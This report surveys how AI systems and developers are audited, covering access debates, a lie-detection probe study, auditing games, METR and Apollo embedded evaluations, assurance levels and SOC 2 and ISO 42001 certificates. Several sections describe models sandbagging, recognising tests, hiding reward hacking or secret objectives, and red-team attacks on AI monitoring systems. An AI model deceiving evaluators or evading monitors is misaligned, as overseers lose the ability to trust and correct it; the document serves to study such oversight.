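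Hiding the queries doesn't help if the company passes the audit honestly and then installs another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far the company can then widen the gap between two groups of equal size, assuming the new model must repeat the audited answers but can give any answer in other cases. The gap can grow by (*N* − *B*)/*s*, where *N* is the number of people whose results the company could usefully reverse, *B* is the number of cases the auditor checks, and *s* is the size of each group.

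In the CV example, the vendor could widen the gap by passing the 800 men it had rejected and rejecting the 150 women it had passed, so *N* is 950. If the auditor checked the 500 most useful cases, the vendor could still widen the gap from five points to 50. This is a worst case, because it assumes the vendor can use a model of unlimited flexibility. The ordinary classifiers that Verma and colleagues tested allowed less manipulation. But their calculation covers a fixed list of people, and a real vendor also gets new applicants whom no auditor has checked.

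The system can also change without any intent to deceive. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that tests of outputs can't show whether the model now serving customers is the one the auditor expected. Proving that it is the expected model requires hardware or cryptography.

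A language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations and can imitate the performance of weaker models. Concealing an ability in this way is called "sandbagging". Because of it, even an honest developer may pass on a misleading result.

### The argument of 2024

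The argument over access predates most of this research. As of early 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading models had involved little more than black-box access. Cen and Alur argued that black-box access was the necessary minimum, because it gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system and lets them choose new tests. They also wrote that its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the company's system responds to auditors as it does to everyone else.

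*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made the opposing case, mainly on the grounds that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot flatters users by adapting to their politics. A thousand even-handed replies would be some evidence that it doesn't, but the next reply might be different. It would be stronger evidence if the auditor could show that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones.

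The paper also described several tools that need more than outputs:

- With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards failure, and doesn't have to guess. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on open models and trying the results on the closed ones.
- By training the model further on a few examples, an auditor can bring back harmful abilities that the developer had tried to train away.
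- With access to each component, an auditor can tell whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.
- With training data and internal test results, an auditor can trace a fault to its source and aim new tests at likely weaknesses.

This survey of techniques was convincing about what more access makes possible, but it didn't measure how much each increase in access improves an audit, or whether an auditor could get the same improvement more cheaply.

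### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, set out to measure this. (Cen is also a co-author of the 2024 paper that called black-box access the minimum.) They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that learns to do the auditor's job from examples with known answers. They then varied three resources and recorded how well the probe performed with each combination:

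- **Access** began with the output alone. It then added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and after that the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data** was the number of queries or examples available to the probe.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe, counted in parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns).

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Spotting a substituted answer | Detecting a lie |
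|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 labelled exchanges per model |
| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Data and compute | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

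In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate a classifier's demographic parity gap. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by 1 to 3. The small benefit from access makes sense, because the gap is a property of the classifier's outputs and the internals add little. The benefit from a larger probe may be partly a product of the experiment, because the probe had to learn how to estimate the gap. A human auditor would subtract one group's average from the other's, which needs almost no computing power.

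For the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by returning the model's response to a different input. The researchers picked a similar input on which the model gave the opposite answer, so that the substitution would be hard to notice. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest response gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

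The probe scored about 0.5 with outputs alone, no matter how much data or compute it had. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first hidden layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps information about the input that later layers discard. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

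An auditor with only outputs can still catch a cheating company by comparing its answers with ones obtained independently, as the canaries that Godinot and colleagues describe do. The probe had no independent answers to compare with, so an auditor who can also pose as an ordinary customer may need less access than this result suggests. The simulated developer was also fairly careless, since it handed over genuine activations for the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues think that many layers of activations would be harder to fake than one output, but they didn't test a developer who tried to fake them.

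The lie-detection task used Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, all with public weights. Each model labeled statements as true or false, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. An answer counted as a lie if the model, under that instruction, mislabeled a statement that it labeled correctly without that instruction. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

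Here, adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the data from 100 to 3,000 examples raised AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers but only about 0.06 with them. Making the probe 25 times larger raised AUROC by at most 0.035 with all 3,000 examples.

On average, thirty times as much data nearly made up for the lack of a hidden layer. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and one hidden layer. Results varied a lot between models, however. From the text of the reply alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral more data could fully replace the hidden layers. A rule on access based on tests of one model might therefore require too much or too little access to another.

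The probes did far worse on kinds of lie they hadn't been trained on. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, models chose a different answer from their usual one under pressure from a user with harmful intentions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test, about the same as guessing. More training data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lie, apparently because they had learned the details of one kind. The poor performance on new kinds of lie is the most worrying result for an auditor, who won't know in advance what kind to look for.

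The study has other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data. The trade-off plots show the best of 64 runs, chosen by their score on the test data, which overstates how well the probes perform. The study defined access as reading activations, so it didn't test the attacks, further training or internal documents that the 2024 argument mostly relied on. It is good evidence that an auditor measuring group differences should ask for more queries before asking for internals, but much weaker evidence about how to search for a fault that nobody has described.

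### Searching for hidden objectives

Auditing games come closer to that kind of search. One team gives a model a secret flaw, and other teams try to find it. In the best-known game, from 2025, the model had learned to exploit faults in how its training was scored and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams worked out the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, according to Goyal and colleagues, could only query the model through the ordinary customer interface.

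This game is weak evidence that auditors need internals, though people often cite it as proof. Only one team worked without internals, and another team with the same access might have succeeded. The game also doesn't separate the value of access to the weights from that of access to the training data, which may contain direct evidence of what a model has learned.

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran a harder game in which the auditors failed even with access to the models' internals. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives. The auditing team spent 160 person-hours reading outputs, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all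 three harmless models and missing one of the two that were underperforming. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, which is still fewer than guessing would get on average.

Training on a single correct worked example restored the full performance of both underperforming models. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may be good enough for an auditor who only wants to know what a model can do, but it would not be for one who has to accuse a developer of concealment.

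Both games involved few people and few models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more audits on more models by using an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained the models not to disclose them. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

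With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. The most successful of these had the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, and reached 58.0%. Tools that examined or altered the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. One that tried to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because models started to report faults they didn't have. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

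This is the strongest evidence against assuming that more access makes a better audit, but it has two qualifications. First, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and often used its tools badly. In one case the internal data pointed to competitive programming problems, which were directly relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it. A more capable auditor might get more from the same data. Second, the tools that worked best needed more than a normal chat window, because the auditor had to write the beginning of the model's reply or remove the chat format. A company could allow this without revealing weights or activations, so auditors should probably ask for it early.

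### Why companies refuse access, and the replies

Companies give three main reasons for refusing this access: internals and documents contain trade secrets, access may expose personal or sensitive information (some of which a model can reproduce from its training data), and someone with enough access could copy the model. Goyal and colleagues agree that these risks exist but note that ordinary query access carries them too. Outsiders have used it to infer characteristics of a model, extract training data and train rival models on its answers. A company that already sells query access to the public has therefore accepted some of this risk.

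*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes technical, physical and legal ways to reduce the extra risk. A company can build a research interface that lets auditors run their tools on the model without downloading the weights. Auditors can also develop tests on a mock version of the model and send them to the company to run on the real one. For auditors who need unrestricted access, the company can provide a secure room on site, much as nuclear facilities admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The law can require auditors to keep what they learn confidential and bar conflicts of interest, as it does in finance. The paper adds that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

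These replies address concerns about secrecy better than concerns about copying. An outsider may be able to reconstruct a model's weights from other internal data, such as the products of weights and activations, so an interface could leak the model without giving direct access to the weights. The paper describes designing a flexible, thorough and secure interface as an open problem. It suggests letting a company object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

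Companies also have reason to refuse access because a thorough audit might reveal poor performance or careless risk management and expose them to lawsuits. Better security won't remove that risk. Confidentiality rules can protect trade secrets, but keeping serious faults confidential would defeat the purpose of the audit. The paper concludes that, without a legal duty, companies have strong incentives to limit what auditors see.

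## How are the leading AI companies audited now?

The leading AI companies let a few outside groups test their models before release. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let some of these groups work inside their companies. The arrangements are voluntary, and each company and group agree in advance on what to examine, how long to take and what the group may publish. Most assessments cover one model or one kind of risk and leave the rest of the company unexamined.

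Many of the published assessments come from METR, a Californian non-profit that studies how much AI agents can do on their own and how dangerous that might be.

### From contract to publication

An assessment begins with a confidentiality agreement. In its early days, METR tested GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would influence the models' release. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR later asked people not to describe this work as auditing.

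METR now publishes its conclusions but still keeps some information confidential. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies have reason to care about these precautions. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

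The two sides also agree on the scope and the access. According to OpenAI, the outside teams that test its models before release use their own methods. But they may get only limited access and information. When METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it ran 38 of its hardest software tasks through the API, the interface that customers' programs use, and received a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It couldn't determine an upper limit for the model's abilities because it didn't have enough hard tasks ready.

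Before publication, the company checks the text for confidential material. In preparing METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review private evidence on whether AI agents could cause harm inside the company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

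### Practice at the end of 2025

Brundage and colleagues surveyed how outside groups were assessing the leading developers as of December 2025. They concluded that "frontier AI auditing", by which they mean rigorous checks based on deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. They examined seven aspects of practice:

- **Reporting.** Developers publish a "system card" with each new model, but the cards often left out the outside group's methods and sometimes its name.
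- **Access.** Most evaluators had only black-box access. A few government institutes had also seen models' reasoning or internal documents.
- **Rigour.** Effort and methods varied widely. Some standard tests were unreliable because the questions had leaked into training data, and attempts to break a model's safeguards depended on the tester's skill.
- **Standardisation.** Each assessment had its own confidential contract, and regulators rarely saw the terms.
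- **Continuity.** Assessments were snapshots. Companies often updated a system without giving outsiders access to reassess it.
- **Scope.** Evaluators mostly tested models. They seldom examined safeguards, management or safety culture.
- **Scale and independence.** Only a few developers took part, all voluntarily, and evaluators relied on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

Access and scope have improved most since then. Besides the four-company report, METR carried out two exercises in which its staff attacked the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks on Anthropic's systems, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities in March 2026. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI, and METR reported more vulnerabilities there in October. OpenAI says it has patched those that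 affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny, a news site on AI. An evaluator with only API access could not have run either exercise, because customers don't interact with these monitoring systems.

Standardisation has moved more slowly. OpenAI, METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, have each published principles or proposals for outside assessments, but no common standard binds them. Auditing is barely more continuous than before, since even the longest of the new assessments have an end date.

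### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which grade an audit by how little the auditor has to take on trust. A high level means the auditor can be confident in the findings, which may be that the company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
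| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, including the model's reasoning; the system with safety filters switched off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and practices | Feasible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; the company's full safety arguments; records of incidents, decisions and computing power; interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
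| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to every model; training data; any process or decision, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

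An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This could be true even if the company's engineers use a riskier version with wider permissions. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when people treat a sound finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

At AAL-2 the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the audited model is the one in use. This would expose a company that had reported only its best results, but not one that had kept an entire training run secret. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to detect a large secret run if the records of computing power are good enough. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that a well-funded organisation is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues give the example of checking whether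 the United States and China are keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

The dates for the two highest levels assume that large investments begin soon. The costs are also very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

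### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

Brundage and colleagues count a review that METR published in October 2025 among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's contributors work at METR, including its president, Chris Painter. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful action by the model itself, such as a coding agent inserting a flaw into the company's security software. Anthropic argued that the risk of such actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible, and that this would also hold for future models within certain limits.

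For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions, along with other internal material. It obtained written answers and interviewed staff. This was more access than METR had been given in any previous evaluation. Because it had seen the full text, it could judge whether the redactions hid anything that weakened Anthropic's case. It agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

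That agreement is useful evidence that the argument was sound given the facts Anthropic supplied, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic supplied all the relevant facts, because an AAL-1 audit can't detect intentional concealment.

METR repeated the exercise for a later model in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). It found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly but could improve the report with more analysis in some places. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews with an account of the differences. This is good practice, because otherwise an auditee could hide the auditor's objections by correcting its report before publication.

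METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development, and found that its argument did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review covering the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

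### Evaluators inside the companies

In these reviews, METR mostly judged a document the company had written. An *embedded evaluator* works inside the company, with access that may come close to an employee's, and can look for evidence the company hasn't written up.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo adds that final tests could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in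 the paper's conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the first two reasons are hard to dispute.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture were also working as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR staff have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. It also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about working as an evaluator.

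In its first large assessment at Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did it. The project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

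METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate is uncertain partly because it depends on how the analyst handles the test scores, and reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

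Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, which the secrecy agreements for its early work did not allow.

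Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. An AAL-2 auditor is supposed to see records of how a company allocates computing power. The assessment had the length, interviews and internal data of an AAL-2 audit, but it did not meet this requirement and covered only one question.

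OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in examining models' internals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months to test four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
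2. Demanding tests don't provoke subversion.
3. Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

This follows the design in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), where the evaluator tries to verify or disprove specific safety claims. A claim like the third gives an auditor a clear target, because one confirmed attempt would refute it.

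Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter for information from conversations with employees. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, for example, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

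METR's assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is less clearly an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

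Mowshowitz praises the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators employee-level access. The published terms support this criticism, because OpenAI gives each group the resources its evaluation needs, whereas someone with an employee's access could follow a lead into another part of the company. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House accord. That may also be true, because the accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator, which is easier to provide than employee-level access.

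### Who pays, and who can say no

The standard warnings about auditors' independence are Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, which both collapsed after accounting frauds that their auditors had failed to stop. Brundage and colleagues cite them to show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditing is especially prone to this problem because there are so few leading developers. An audit firm that depended on their fees could lose a large part of its income by upsetting one of them.

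The proposed safeguards become stricter at higher levels. All auditors would disclose conflicts of interest. From AAL-2, auditors would need more varied sources of revenue, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. From AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor.

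METR has largely avoided the problem of fees. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Donations fund its work, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR still needs access, and it acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Of the 15 model evaluations listed on the same page, 12 were partnerships with the developer, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

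Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

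METR's record is some evidence that social ties haven't silenced it. It has published unfavourable reviews and told readers about Anthropic's redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team there, who declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. But none of this can show whether METR would have been tougher on people it didn't know.

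The objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank can't cancel its own examination. Anthropic could drop the check on computing power, and METR could only report that.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval, and it could withdraw a negligent auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as accountants do. This would give a company a reason to grant access, but only if it has to publish the result or has customers who care about it.

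The paper would still leave most auditing to private organisations. It argues that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and can't easily match the pace of the industry, and that private auditing would avoid giving one institution too much power over AI. Government would set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain from this arrangement, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The paper also notes that government institutes in Britain and the United States have found problems before release that developers then fixed, so a lack of expertise isn't a complete objection to public auditing.

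Whether the auditor is private or public also matters less than whether it has a legal right to the evidence. A legislature could give that right to an accredited private firm or a government inspector. Illinois will go part of the way in 2028, when independent audits become mandatory for large developers.

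## What does a certificate or an assurance report prove?

A business that buys an AI service can rarely inspect the provider's staff and servers. It can instead ask for an assurance report or a certificate, which shows that an outside auditor has examined some of the provider's procedures. These documents are good evidence that the provider followed those procedures during a stated period, but much weaker evidence that its AI systems are safe.

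### From management's claim to a signed opinion

The general international standard for this work is IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB, or International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, writes standards for accountants, and this one covers claims about anything except past financial results. Many such claims concern *controls*, which are procedures meant to prevent or catch a particular problem. A typical engagement has six steps:

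1. The auditor and the company agree on the scope and the criteria.
2. Management makes a claim, for example that its controls over model releases worked throughout the year.
3. The auditor works out where the claim is most likely to be wrong.
4. The auditor tests the controls, usually on a sample of cases.
5. Management confirms in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of.
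6. The auditor weighs the evidence, including any that contradicts the claim, and signs a written conclusion.

An assurance report's conclusion gives either reasonable or limited assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as that the company has complied with a law "in all material respects". For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk, may check fewer items and rely more on asking staff, and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the claim is materially wrong. According to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ* (2025), an audit of company accounts gives reasonable assurance and a review of accounts gives limited assurance.

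Neither level of assurance corresponds to a percentage. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because auditors test selectively, controls can fail, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

An auditor who finds a serious but contained problem gives a *qualified* conclusion, endorsing the claim "except for" that problem. If the problem is serious and widespread, the conclusion is *adverse*. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give any conclusion.

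Accountants who can't judge a machine-learning test may bring in an outside expert. They must check the expert's competence and objectivity, and they remain responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended the rules on outside experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### SOC 2 reports

AI companies commonly give business customers a SOC 2 report, a type of assurance report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 auditors follow the AICPA's standards rather than ISAE 3000, but the logic is similar. They judge a company's controls against criteria in up to five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. According to arc42's *SOC 2*, the criteria date from 2017 and the guidance on applying them was last revised in 2022. They were therefore not written for today's AI agents.

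In a type 1 assurance report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed at a single date. In a type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, typically three to twelve months according to Infosec Conferences, a directory of security events.

The main sections of a SOC 2 report are the auditor's opinion, management's claim and a description of the system, according to *A Guide to SOC 2 Reporting* by A-LIGN, a firm that carries out these audits. A type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and their results. The auditor's opinion is essential, but *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, by the audit firm Linford & Co, describes a software vendor that had put together its own "SOC 2" without an auditor, using a management claim and a list of controls.

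### One control, followed through an audit

Suppose an AI developer's procedure requires a named reviewer to approve every model before release. For a type 1 report, the auditor would read the procedure and confirm that it was in place on the chosen date. For a type 2 report, the auditor would have to find out whether staff followed it all year.

The auditor first needs a complete list of releases, called the *population*. The list should come from the system that puts models into service, because a sample drawn from the folder of signed approvals could never include an unapproved release.

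Suppose the list has 240 releases. ISAE 3000 doesn't set a sample size but leaves the extent of testing to the auditor's judgement, so take a sample of 25 as an example. For each one, the auditor compares the approval record with the release record. Any departure from the rule is an *exception*:

- Nobody approved the release.
- The approval came after the release.
- The person who approved it was not one of the named reviewers.
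- The reviewer approved version 4.1, but the developer released version 4.2.

If a reviewer approved a model after looking at it for 30 seconds, an auditor would not normally record an exception unless the rule specified what the reviewer had to do.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 12 of the 240 releases had no approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all of them about 26% of the time. The auditor would need to check 52 releases to bring that chance below 5%. If only one release had no approval, a sample of 25 would miss it about 90% of the time, and the auditor would have to check 228 releases to be 95% sure of finding it. The risk of missing an unapproved release is acceptable for a control that guards against many small errors, but much less so if a single bad release could do great harm.

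Now suppose the auditor finds one exception, an approval dated two days after the release. It could be the only lapse in the whole year, or one of about 40. The auditor would investigate the cause and check whether another control had caught the problem. The report should list the exception among the test results, but the opinion may still be favourable if the auditor judges that the control worked well enough. A customer who read only the opinion would then not learn about the late approval.

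### Certifying an AI management system

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to manage its AI. A certification body audits the management system and issues a certificate if it meets the standard.

NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces the rules certifiers must follow. The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, mainly from documents. In stage 2, they check that the organisation has put it into practice and follows its own policies. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

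The certifier makes surveillance visits in the first and second years, but these visits need not cover the whole system. It carries out a full renewal audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. The certifier normally agrees the dates with the client in advance, but it can visit at short notice, for instance after a complaint.

To check the release rule, the auditors would read the procedure in stage 1 and examine a sample of releases in stage 2. They would record missing approvals as a *nonconformity*. The certifier could grant the certificate after accepting the client's plan to fix a minor nonconformity, but it would have to verify the fix for a major one before granting the certificate. The audit report must state that the auditors relied on samples.

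Some of these rules apply to certifiers of any management system. According to ISO (2025), ISO/IEC 42006 adds the requirements that are specific to AI. These are the most important:

- **Experience.** Each auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems.
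- **Conflicts of interest.** Certifiers may not advise their clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk.
- **Time.** Certifiers must calculate the length of the audit by a set method, and may not cut the total.
- **Withheld evidence.** Certifiers must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If they can't audit the system adequately without it, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

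One year of experience with AI is not much for judging a leading developer's risk assessment. An audit team can bring in technical experts, which helps. But for up to two years after 2025, someone can qualify to lead a team after taking part in three information-security audits instead of three AI audits.

### What AI companies' certificates cover

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, its *Trust Portal*, a help page from Anthropic and a certificate that A-LIGN (2025) issued to the software company Automation Anywhere describe these scopes:

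| Company | Document | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 type 2 report for July 2025 to June 2026 | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy controls for the API and ChatGPT business products |
| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for its consumer and business AI products and models |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 types 1 and 2; ISO/IEC 42001 | Commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API |
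| Automation Anywhere | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, October 2025 | Management system for its AI-based automation products, including its use of other companies' language models |

A certificate or assurance report applies only to the products and criteria in its scope. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the business versions of ChatGPT, the API and the coding assistant Codex under its security and privacy audits, but not the consumer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's SOC 2 report also leaves out processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Only customers with a portal account can download the report, so the public can't see whether the auditor found exceptions.

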